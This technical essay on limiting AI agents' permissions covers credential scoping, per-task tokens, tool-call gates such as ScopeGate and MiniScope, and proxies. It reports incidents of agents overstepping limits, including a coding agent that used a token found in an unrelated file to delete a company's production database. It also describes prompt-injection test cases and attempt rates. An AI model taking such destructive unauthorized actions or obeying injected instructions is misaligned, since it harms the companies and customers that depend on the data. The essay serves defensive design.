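Some tasks have no single smallest credential that is enough to do them. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. For about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office products, and 3.2% of tasks in Google's services, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient and as small as possible, but neither contained the other.

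One such task is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The `bigquery` permission covers 286 methods in 10 services and allows changes to data, while `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 methods in 27 services but allows only reading. A company should prefer the read-only permission if it worries about damage, but may prefer `bigquery` if it worries about leaks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages do not measure how often working agents encounter this problem.

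Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help an administrator choose between permissions that allow the same task. For example, either of two permissions lets an application list and create permission grants. One gives access to 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other to 11, yet Microsoft rates both 4. The administrator therefore has to check what each permission covers.

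### How excess accumulates

Surapani and colleagues observe that the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them broad credentials at the start. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes the typical result as a fixed set of credentials that covers every task the agent's role might involve. If several tools share one key, the key needs the permissions of all of them, so a tool that only tracks parcels may use a key that can also issue refunds.

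An agent's permissions also grow as its work expands. In July 2026, Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick and the agent only needs to read. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, which was already too broad, the team adds write access and grants more than it intended. Microsoft also warns that access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk in each system separately, but the combination allows actions that nobody approved as a whole.

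An agent added to an old application starts with all the permissions that application has accumulated. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, a post by a consultancy that maintains such systems, describes a team that spends two weeks deciding what its agent may do. The agent then runs as the application and can use all of the application's keys and accounts, whatever the team decided. An audit typically finds a service account that was created for one integration and now serves six. Each new integration widened the account's access, and nobody narrowed it.

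Convective recommends that, before anyone defines the agent's role, the company deploying it list every credential the application holds, check with each provider what the credential can reach, name an owner for it, and revoke any that nobody can justify. Revoking takes the most time, because the people who knew what might break have often left. Convective sells this kind of work and gives no count of affected systems, but its advice to check permissions with the provider rather than infer them from the credential's original purpose is sound.

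### How many companies limit their agents

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders about these practices for a report called *Agents Without Guardrails*. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* dates the report to August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying least privilege.

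The headline figure, that 65% had seen an agent go too far, is harder to interpret because it does not show how often excess privilege was to blame. TechInformed gives the wording as "outside its intended scope or authorized access". That covers both an agent that deletes the wrong file with a permission it needs for other work and one that enters a system it should never have reached. About 29% of all respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation, and 36% reported a near miss.

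Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Cequence, which sells protection for agents, commissioned the survey. Even with a random sample of this size, the percentages could be off by about seven points. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 53%, from a survey that another vendor, Zenity, commissioned. Together, the two surveys make it likely that such incidents are common, but they don't establish a precise rate.

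Cequence also reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many left working credentials behind. Once a pilot ends, its agent no longer needs any access, so everything its credential allows is excess.

### Limits an administrator can set in advance

An agent with its own account does not inherit permissions that a person or another program needed for unrelated work. For Google Drive, Anthropic advises administrators to create a separate user for Claude and share only the folders it needs. If a product has no service accounts, administrators can buy a regular user seat for the agent.

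A new account can still have broad access. With Google's domain-wide delegation setting, a service account can impersonate any user in a company unless an administrator restricts it to one user. The store's service account would also keep its nine permissions even if no other program used it.

It is unclear how many agents have their own accounts. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents said they required and enforced a unique identity for every agent, and only 3% said agents shared or inherited credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance concluded from another survey that most agents lack distinct identities and inherit existing permissions.

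Separating read access from write access removes the most damaging operations. Anthropic recommends read-only access for documents, data warehouses, monitoring and sales systems, and write access mainly for code and issue trackers. Microsoft recommends different roles for collecting evidence and for acting on it. Separation only helps if the agent cannot use read and write credentials at once, because an agent with both has the permissions of both. Claude Tag's channel-level credentials can keep the two apart.

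Limiting a credential to particular records or folders removes access to everything else. The store could create a database view (a saved query that works like a table) showing only the delivery status of recent orders. In cloud systems, such limits can also keep data from leaving the company. Anthropic warns in its instructions for connecting Claude to Amazon's cloud that a role can reach another organisation's storage if both sides' policies allow it. An attacker could open a storage area to the store's role, which could then copy customer records there if it may write anywhere. The store can prevent this by naming only its own storage in the role's policy.

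A credential that can create other credentials may undo all these limits. For Google's cloud, Anthropic offers a setting that blocks requests for new credentials before they leave its proxy.

Restricted keys apply similar limits to services that otherwise use one powerful key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* explains that the payment company's ordinary secret key can do anything in an account, including issue refunds and trigger payouts. With a restricted key, the owner chooses "None", "Read" or "Write" for each type of resource, and "Write" includes "Read". If the store issued refunds through Stripe, it could give the agent a key that can issue and look up refunds but not trigger payouts. These settings cannot cap the amount of a refund, so the store would need another control for that.

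Stripe suggests using the request log to choose a new key's permissions. The owner lists the successful calls, grants read permission where the program only fetched data and write permission where it changed something, and tests the new key before retiring the old one. This works well for a program that does the same thing every day. An agent's log is a weaker guide, since it records what the agent did, including anything it should not have done. It may also miss a permission the agent needs only in an emergency.

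### One credential for Mara and the supervisors

Suppose the store keeps `run_query` and changes only the service account. Supervisors want to issue refunds through the agent, but Mara should have no more access through it than she has in the database.

| What the service account may do | Operations Mara gains | Supervisors can issue refunds through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 8 | yes |
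| read all three tables | 2 | no |
| read orders | 0 | no |
| read orders, write refunds | 1 | yes |

If the agent's account could only read the three tables, the refund for order 4417 would fail. But Mara could still ask the agent for a customer's address or a list of every refund the store has paid, even though she can't open the customer or refund table herself.

An account that can only read orders doesn't let Mara do anything she couldn't already do, as expected from the least-privileged-member condition. The supervisors then have to enter each refund in the database by hand. This may be acceptable for five refunds a week, but if the store wanted the agent for refunds, this account makes it safe by preventing it from doing that job.

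The account in the last row does exactly what the refund task requires, but it also gives Mara back the operation the store wanted to keep from her. No choice of K avoids this conflict, because the credential is the same whoever asks.

A separate agent for supervisors would avoid the conflict, much as a private channel does in Claude Tag, but a company with many roles would need many agents.

### A credential for each task

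The alternative is to issue a new credential for each task. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, proposes a design in which the credential expires by the time the task ends.

1. Someone writes a template for a kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel".
2. When a task starts, software outside the model takes the intersection of the template, the permissions of whoever started the task, and the agent's own permissions. It also applies any rules set by the owner of the data.
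3. The software issues a credential for that intersection. In Silverlock's example, an agent may read three named tables for the next ten minutes. The credential works only together with a second key in the host software, so a thief who copies it cannot use it alone.
4. The software checks every action against these limits. If the agent reads protected data, it can remove further permissions, which do not return until a new task begins.

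If P is the set of operations in the template, the credential for a request from user u allows

K ∩ P ∩ D(u).

For a refund, P contains "read orders" and "write refunds". Mara's request produces a credential that can only read orders, and a supervisor's produces one that can also issue the refund. Supervisors can still issue refunds through the agent, but Mara gains no extra permissions by using it.

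The template also blocks injected refunds that the intersection rule allows. If a supervisor asks for a summary of a complaint, an instruction hidden in the complaint cannot trigger a refund, because the template for summaries does not include refunds.

Silverlock illustrates step 4 with an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers each night. At first, the agent may contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the software withdraws that permission before the model sees the text. A memo in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the request fails. The agent can still post its result to the finance team, but only as a status and totals, with no free text that could carry account details. This is a worked example of a proposed architecture, and Silverlock reports no tests of it.

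How long each permission should last is a separate question. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures excess by counting the unneeded permissions at each step and adding up the counts. For example, a supervisor might ask the agent to check an order, find the customer's address and record a refund, with each step needing one permission.

| When the agent has each permission | Check order | Find address | Record refund | Total excess |
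|---|---|---|---|---|
| throughout the task | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| from first use until the task ends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 12 simulated workflows, the three arrangements averaged 26, 13 and 0. Granting permissions later, as the second arrangement did, halved the total but didn't reduce the 13 that came from permissions remaining after their last use. The third arrangement's average was zero by construction, because Yu and colleagues told the software what each step needed.

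They also let a small model, Qwen2 7B, handle one email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where permissions remained active after use, and in none of the three where they expired after each step. The model tried to send it whenever it still had permission, so the protection came from the expiry. With one workflow and so few runs, this only confirms that the mechanism can work.

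Microsoft suggests a less drastic arrangement, in which the agent keeps one identity with minimal permissions and temporarily receives more when a workflow requires them. The extra permissions need to expire automatically, because Microsoft warns that temporary access otherwise becomes permanent in practice.

Templates suit scheduled jobs better than chats. A reconciliation job does the same task every night, but Mara may ask for anything in a chat, so something has to decide which template applies. Surapani and colleagues point out that tasks described in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. They recommend judging such systems by the legitimate actions they block and the work they create for users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

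Silverlock's model also assumes that one set of permissions, fixed at the start, governs the whole task. Silverlock describes agents shared by people with different permissions as an open problem.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's plan to calculate the permissions for each request, so nobody has to write a template. It is designed for assistants that connect to a person's own accounts, such as Gmail or Slack.

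1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to find which methods every scope allows. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, where one scope is above another if it allows everything the other does and more.
2. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows.
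4. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user to allow them once, for the session or permanently, or to refuse.
5. A checker compares each tool call with the approved scopes. If the call is within them, the checker forwards it with the user's real credential.

For step 3, let xᵥ be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it does not. The solver minimizes

Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

on condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call. The calculation uses the hierarchy because names can mislead. In Outlook, for example, Zhu and colleagues found that `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include everything in `Mail.Read`.

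Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can produce a larger grant than necessary, because many calls have several possible scopes. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods do. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope A allows three methods, including the first call, and scope B allows four, including the second. Scope C allows six, including both. The narrowest scopes for the separate calls are A and B. The solver adds up the methods each scope allows, so it selects C, with a total of six, over A and B, with a total of seven. If A and B have no methods in common, C is the smaller grant. But if they share two, they allow only five methods between them, and the solver still selects C because it counts the shared methods twice.

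Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on artificial requests for ten real applications and compared it with language models that chose the scopes themselves. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. When the stronger models made errors, they mostly granted too much access. Newer models may do better. In Xu's test, six frontier models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, although they had the easier task of picking from a prepared list. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the agent's running time.

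The solver also found six real connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough. Its interface described only reading email, but the scopes also allowed changing and deleting it. Claude's Google Drive connector was also described as read-only, but it had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. These results are from December 2025, and the connectors may have changed since.

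MiniScope finds the least access that the agent's plan needs, but the plan itself may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The solver then correctly determines that the plan needs full access to the mailbox, and the attack fails only if the user notices and refuses. If the user had already granted full access, MiniScope would not prompt them again. MiniScope also does not restrict what a permitted call contains, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

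The choice of cost function can also matter. By Xu's counts, a cost based on the number of methods would favour `bigquery`, which can change data, over the read-only permission. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique.

Unlike Cloudflare's model, MiniScope leaves the underlying credential as broad as before and relies on the checker to limit its use. This shrinks T rather than K in the formula for effective authority. A bug in the checker could therefore expose everything in the user's account, whereas the service itself would enforce the limits of a narrower credential.

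### Two incidents

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings. The company's founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

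The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete storage. A single request deleted the production volume and the backups stored in it in nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the next day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

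Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms that the agent used a token with access to everything in the customer's account. It also says that Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. Railway has since made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. This change makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful but leaves the token's permissions unchanged.

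The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project, but acknowledges that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, and he does not say that they allow domain changes without also allowing deletions. A token for staging alone would have protected the production volume, but a company usually needs its domains in production, and a production token might not have protected the volume. A token that expired before the agent found it would also have prevented the deletion. Giving the agent its own narrow account would not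 have been enough, because the agent used a credential that nobody had given it.

The other incident, at Amazon in December 2025, involved Kiro, the company's own coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays the Financial Times's account. Amazon told The Stack that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. The company blamed an engineer's role with "broader permissions than expected" and called this a problem of access control, not AI autonomy.

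Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the people operating them, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. If so, the intersection rule would have allowed Kiro's actions, because the engineer's role was too broad. A separate role for Kiro, without permission to change the production system, would have prevented the outage even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

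Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. This is generally true of excess privilege, because the target system checks the role, not the judgment of whoever is using it. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access.

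## Restricting which tools and calls the agent can use

An organisation can also leave a credential's permissions unchanged and limit the requests the agent can make with it. In the formula for effective authority, this shrinks T, the set of operations the tool path allows, without changing K. Three controls limit requests in this way.

| Control | What it restricts | Example for the store |
|---|---|---|
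| Tool list | the tools that the agent has | a tool that looks up an order, but no `run_query` |
| Argument check | the values that a call may carry | refunds of at most 50 euros |
| Proxy rule | the host, path and HTTP method of a web request | only GET requests to `api.store.example/orders` |

The host is the server's name, and the path is the part of the address after it. The HTTP method is the first word of a web request and indicates the request's type. GET normally fetches something, POST submits something and DELETE removes something.

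A list of allowed tools can't allow a refund of 38 euros while blocking one of 38,000. A proxy rule usually can't either, because the amount is in the request body, not the URL. A check on the call's arguments can, but only for calls that pass through it.

### Checking every access

In a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object. The principle covers startup, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the permission may have changed.

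Surapani and colleagues apply this to agents by deciding whether to allow each tool call when it is made. They reject using a broad credential issued at the start to authorize every later call.

A check restricts the agent only if the agent can't reach the credential another way. Suppose the store puts a check in front of its refund tool, but the agent also has a shell, a tool that runs any command, on a computer that stores the database password in a file. The agent can read the password and connect to the database directly, bypassing the check. The PocketOS deletion happened in much the same way, using a token the agent found in an unrelated file. Before counting a restriction in T, an administrator has to find every route to the credential and confirm that each one passes through the check.

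Claude Tag's proxy closes the most obvious of these routes, because neither the model nor its working environment receives the key, so Claude can't find it by reading files there. When Claude uses Amazon's command-line program, for example, the program signs each request with placeholder values. According to Anthropic, the proxy then replaces this signature with one made using the real credential.

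The proxy's rules do not apply to someone who uses a copy of the key without going through the proxy. To connect Claude to Google's BigQuery, an administrator creates a key, which downloads to their computer as a file. Some companies have a network perimeter around their data and must open it for Claude's account. Anthropic tells these companies to delete the file once the connection works, because anyone with a valid key for that account could then pass the perimeter from anywhere.

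Some of Claude's own requests also bypass these rules. Anthropic sends GitHub traffic through a separate proxy, which limits Claude to the repositories an administrator has granted, although Claude may still be able to copy other public ones. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers, so Claude may still read what a search returns from a host that is not on the permitted list, even though it cannot open that host's pages.

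### Tool lists

Removing a tool from the list that the model receives makes a call to it unlikely, but the model can still write one, perhaps because a document mentions the tool by name. The software that runs the calls therefore has to reject it. In *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that hosts agents, a company can shorten the list, and a separate permission check allows or rejects each call.

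The check first rejects any call on a fixed list of unsafe calls. In read-only mode, it then rejects every tool that isn't marked read-only. Next, it rejects any call that matches a deny rule. Only then can another rule allow the call or refer it to a person, so a permissive rule cannot override the earlier refusals. The check treats built-in tools and tools from outside servers alike. Read-only mode depends on tools being marked correctly. If somebody marked `run_query` as read-only because people mostly use it to look things up, the mode would let it delete records.

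Replacing the store's `run_query` tool with `get_order` and `issue_refund` cuts Mara's effective authority from nine operations to two, as calculated earlier. She can no longer use the agent to read notes about customers or delete the orders table, but she can still issue refunds because `issue_refund` is available to anyone who can message the agent.

The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. When the store went from one tool to two, its agent could perform seven fewer operations.

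### Three frameworks and their defaults

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that takes the model's tool calls and runs the matching code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. The aim was to find out whether anything checks the values in a call before the call takes effect.

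LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model wrote, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but by default these cannot reliably stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a "not found" message to the model and does not treat the attempt as a security event. The Stripe toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a restricted key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies.

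All three therefore limit which tools the agent can use, but none of them authorizes argument values by default. Validating an argument's form is not enough, because if an account number only has to be a string, an attacker's account number also passes.

The finding concerns defaults in particular versions of the code. A developer can add a human approval step to LangChain, or put the check inside the tool, as Quarkslab did with its medical assistant. The audit doesn't cover what Stripe's hosted tool server does internally. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the result as a gap that developers need to fill, not a vulnerability in any of the products. That seems right, though a developer who sees the framework reject a malformed call could easily assume it also rejects an unauthorized one.

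The gap matters more if models write such calls often. In a companion test, 27 models worked on tasks that included text with an injected instruction, which presented an unauthorized action as a required step. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, and the 15 flagship models attempted it 18.9% of the time.

The averages hide a wide spread. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini tried the action every time. Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, but others had high rates. In separate runs, the framing of the instruction made a large difference:

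| Model | Attempt rate, crude instruction | Attempt rate, instruction fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

The rate for Latam-GPT, a version of Llama 3.1 70B for Latin America, fell in Spanish but rose in English. A developer who tested gemma-3-12b-it with only crude instructions would have concluded that it was safe.

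These rates count attempts in a sealed test environment, so they do not measure how often attackers succeed against real companies. One researcher wrote all the scenarios for the paired runs, each scenario had a single turn, and the comparison between cheaper and flagship models has no confidence interval. Mellafe Zuvic also only infers from prices that companies use the cheaper models for high-volume work. Still, the flagship average is nearly one in five, far too high for a model to be the only check on payments.

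### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program between the model and the tools that either allows or denies each call. It has five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate denies the call if the company's policy does not list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** For each argument that the policy restricts, the value must be on a list. A payout, for example, may go only to the merchant's own account.
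3. **Money ceiling.** In a payment or refund, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Where the policy requires it, trusted software must supply a key by which the payment system can recognise a repeated request, so that a retry does not pay twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every stage. If an error occurs along the way, it denies the call.

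ScopeGate makes the decision without a model, and no part of its policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. An injected instruction can change the account number in a call but not the list that ScopeGate checks it against. A company can run ScopeGate inside its application, as a local proxy or as a central gateway. The protection is the same in all three setups, as long as every call with side effects goes through ScopeGate.

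In the main demonstration, a fixed piece of text stood in for the model's output. It called a tool that changes the merchant's payout account, with an attacker's account as the new value. LangChain's normal path ran the call. ScopeGate denied the same call at the authorization stage. The other tests were as follows:

| Test | Unauthorized calls | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get past the checks | 48 | 48 |
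| An attacking model that received the reason for each denial, over 40 rounds | 29 | 29 |
| Latam-GPT as a payment agent | 10 | 10 |

In the other 11 rounds with the attacking model, nine calls were malformed, and ScopeGate allowed the two legitimate ones. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test with two cheaper models. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug that let an earlier version accept an invalid amount, and Mellafe Zuvic fixed it before the final count.

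The fixed output gives LangChain and ScopeGate an identical call, so the comparison is exact. The comparison shows that the framework runs a well-formed call whatever account the call contains. Evidence of how often a model would write that call has to come from the tests with live models.

The payments were mocked, so a stand-in recorded each change and no money moved. This can show that the call reached the code that would have changed the account, but a real payment company might have refused the change after its own checks. Real payments can also time out or go through twice, and the test gives no evidence of how the design would handle either problem because the stand-in always answers properly.

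ScopeGate makes its comparisons in ordinary code, so repeating the same attack would add little. The strength of the results depends on whether the 48 attempts included the right attacks, and Mellafe Zuvic says the results prove nothing about attacks outside the set. The ten legitimate calls are weaker evidence, because even a policy that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in five would let ten in a row through about 11% of the time.

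The design would help the store more against injected text than against Mara. By Mellafe Zuvic's definition, whether a call is authorized depends on the person and session behind it, but the published algorithm uses that context only to find the idempotency key. A refund ceiling of 50 euros would therefore apply to both Mara and a supervisor, unless the host software loaded a different policy for each. The algorithm also checks each argument separately, so it would allow a refund of 50 euros on a mug that cost 12. Ten such refunds would cost the store 500 euros.

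### Values that depend on the task

A fixed list works well for payout accounts, because a merchant has only a few, but the store cannot list in advance which orders will qualify for a refund. *ToolFence* (2026) instead derives the permitted values from the user's request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model call receives only the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a plan that lists the permitted calls, how often the agent may make each one, and where each argument must come from. A value may be fixed in advance, taken from a particular field of an earlier call's result, or left to the agent if the argument carries no authority. Ordinary software then compares each call with the plan.

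If Mara asks for a refund on order 4417, the plan could fix the order number, require the amount to match the price that `get_order` returns, and put no restrictions on the wording of the note to the customer. A complaint that demands 500 euros could not change the refund amount.

This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may come from a model. The planning model never reads the complaint, so the complaint cannot corrupt the plan, but the model may still misunderstand the request. The protection also weakens if the task relies on untrusted text. If a supervisor asks the agent to refund whatever each customer claims to have paid, the plan has to take the amounts from the complaints.

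ToolFence's plan limits the agent to what the user asked for. It would not stop Mara's refund, because she asked for it. The store would therefore need a separate check on her permissions.

Arguments can also carry information out of a company. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on agents that disclose data through tool calls, proposes a monitor to guard against this. When a company registers a tool, it fixes the tool's destination and the argument fields that a call may contain. The monitor rejects unknown tools and extra fields. ScopeGate's algorithm also rejects unknown tools, but it does not restrict arguments that the policy does not mention.

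The monitor also records where protected data came from and what the agent may use it for. For example, a company might allow software to derive a rating from a customer's income for a financing request but not for marketing. The monitor would then block a marketing call that contained the rating, even if the call did not include the income. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a decision about any tool call needs to take account of who passed authority to whom and where the text that prompted the call came from.

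### Hosts, paths and methods in Claude Tag

Claude Tag relies less on tool lists than the store's original agent does. Claude works in an isolated environment where it can write its own web requests with general command-line programs. A short list of tools would not confine it, so the proxy applies the limits.

For each credential, an administrator lists the hosts the proxy may send it to, and Anthropic does not allow "any host" as an entry. After saving the credential, the administrator can usually restrict it further by path and method, for example, allowing GET but not DELETE. The proxy applies the change within about a minute.

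A service's first credential may briefly work in all of Slack before the administrator can restrict it by path or method. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests putting the credential in a new bundle, a set of access settings that applies nowhere at first. The administrator can then add the restrictions and choose the channels last.

Limiting which hosts an agent can reach doesn't limit what it can do on those hosts. According to Anthropic's *Connect Stripe*, the form for the payment service comes with one host, `api.stripe.com`, already filled in. Looking up a refund and issuing one both use that host. Anthropic therefore also recommends a restricted key with read-only permissions, which limits what the agent can do in the account.

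Path rules are finer-grained, but Anthropic warns that all these restrictions control which endpoints Claude can call, "not which records those endpoints return". Suppose the store allows GET requests to `/orders` and blocks `/customers`. Claude can still fetch every order that the service account can read. If the reply for an order includes the buyer's name and address, Mara can get those too, despite the block on `/customers`. Anthropic advises using the restrictions alongside an account with narrower permissions, not instead of one.

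### Read-only methods that write, and reads that need POST

An administrator can also let Claude reach a host without a credential, such as a supplier's status page. The default for such a host is "Read-only", which permits the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Web standards define these methods as safe, meaning that the sender does not ask for any change. But a rule based on methods can block harmless reads and let changes through.

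A rule that allows only GET requests can block reads as well as writes, as it would in BigQuery. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for running a query there, specifies POST even for a query that only reads, because the SQL statement is in the body of the request. The same address also accepts statements that insert, update or delete rows. The store would have to allow POST for Claude to run any query at this address, and the rule would then no longer separate reading from writing.

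Administrators have to make that distinction through the account's permissions. Anthropic's BigQuery connector uses a token with a read-only scope, so Google refuses direct requests to create or delete tables. But queries still run with whatever permissions the account's roles allow, and the connector has no setting for which datasets Claude may query. Anthropic tells administrators to grant read access to specific datasets in Google Cloud.

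MCP servers have the same problem, since they also receive tool calls as POST requests. If the store offered `get_order` and `issue_refund` through an MCP server, a ban on POST would disable both.

A new web standard, the QUERY method, may eventually let a proxy allow queries while blocking POST requests. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) point out in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that nobody can recognise a POST request as a harmless query without knowing the particular server. QUERY is defined as safe, but its requests can carry a body, as POST requests can. For now, BigQuery still requires POST, according to its reference page, and Claude Tag's read-only setting does not include QUERY.

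Even a request that uses a safe method can change data if the server allows it. Some websites have put actions in URLs, such as `page?do=delete`. The HTTP standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action for GET requests, because search engines and other programs follow links automatically. A proxy cannot detect whether the owner has done so. If an old page on the store's internal site issued a refund whenever somebody opened `/refund?order=4417`, a rule that allowed only GET requests to that site would let the refund through.

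Read-only access can also leak information, because the URL of a GET request can contain data. Claude Tag lets an administrator allow access to every host at once, with read-only as the default. In a channel where Claude can look up customers, an injected instruction might lead it to send their details to an outside server using only GET requests. Allowing only a short list of hosts is much safer in such a channel.

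### A gateway that the company runs

Companies that need finer rules can put their own program between Claude and their systems. Anthropic's *Connect a gateway* describes how it works:

1. Claude sends a request to the gateway, and Anthropic's proxy attaches a signed token that identifies the company and the agent. Each Slack channel has its own agent.
2. The gateway verifies the token and decides whether this agent may make this request.
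3. If so, the gateway replaces the token with the company's own credential and forwards the request.

Anthropic then holds no long-lived credential for the systems behind the gateway. The store would write the gateway's rules, so it could check the whole request and compare the amount of a refund with the price of the order.

The gateway also has to check that the token belongs to the right company. Anthropic signs all its customers' tokens in the same way, so a token with a valid signature could still come from another company's agent. When an administrator connects a gateway, Anthropic can test this check by sending a token from outside the organisation, which the gateway must reject, and one from a reserved test agent, which it must accept. The administrator may skip the test by entering a reason. Passing the test shows that the gateway can keep other companies out, but the store would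 have to test its own refund rules separately.

The gateway still could not distinguish Mara from a supervisor. Anthropic's *Token reference* states that the token "carries no claims about the person behind the request". The token can identify the Slack channel, so the store could allow refunds in a private supervisors' channel and refuse them in #support. But the gateway would treat everyone in a channel the same, so it cannot apply the intersection rule from this token, and it would accept Mara's refunds if somebody added her to the supervisors' channel.

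### Narrow tools and general ones

With only `get_order` and `issue_refund`, the agent can no longer answer Mara's original question about how many orders went out on Monday, because `get_order` finds one order at a time. The store could add `count_orders`, but a programmer will have to write another tool when somebody asks for the average delivery time. `run_query` could answer both questions.

Checking the arguments of a general tool is difficult. Software can check an account number by comparing it with a list, but an SQL statement or a shell command is a small program, and the software would have to work out everything it might do. For SQL, it is usually more reliable to have the database enforce the limits through the database account's permissions.

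This suggests a general tool for reading and a narrow one for writing, each with its own credential. Let Kₜ be what the credential of tool t allows, and Tₜ what the tool itself lets through. The agent's reach is then

⋃ₜ (Kₜ ∩ Tₜ).

The store could keep `run_query` but connect it with an account that can only read orders, and give `issue_refund` a separate account that can write to the refunds table. The agent could then count orders again, but it would still have only the two operations that the narrow tools allowed. The credentials have to stay separate, because if `run_query` could use the refund tool's account, Mara could write her own refunds of any size in SQL.

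| The agent's tools | Mara's effective operations | Refunds Mara can issue | Can the agent count Monday's orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_query` with the full account | 9 | any amount | yes |
| `get_order` and `issue_refund` | 2 | any amount | no |
| the same, with a ceiling | 2 | up to 50 euros each | no |
| `run_query` that can only read orders, and `issue_refund` with a ceiling | 2 | up to 50 euros each | yes |
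| the same, but `issue_refund` only for supervisors | 1 | none | yes |

In the last row, the host software looks up who is asking and withholds the refund tool from Mara. It must also reject any call to that tool during her requests, in case the model writes one anyway. The fourth row suits the store better if it wants support staff to make small refunds.

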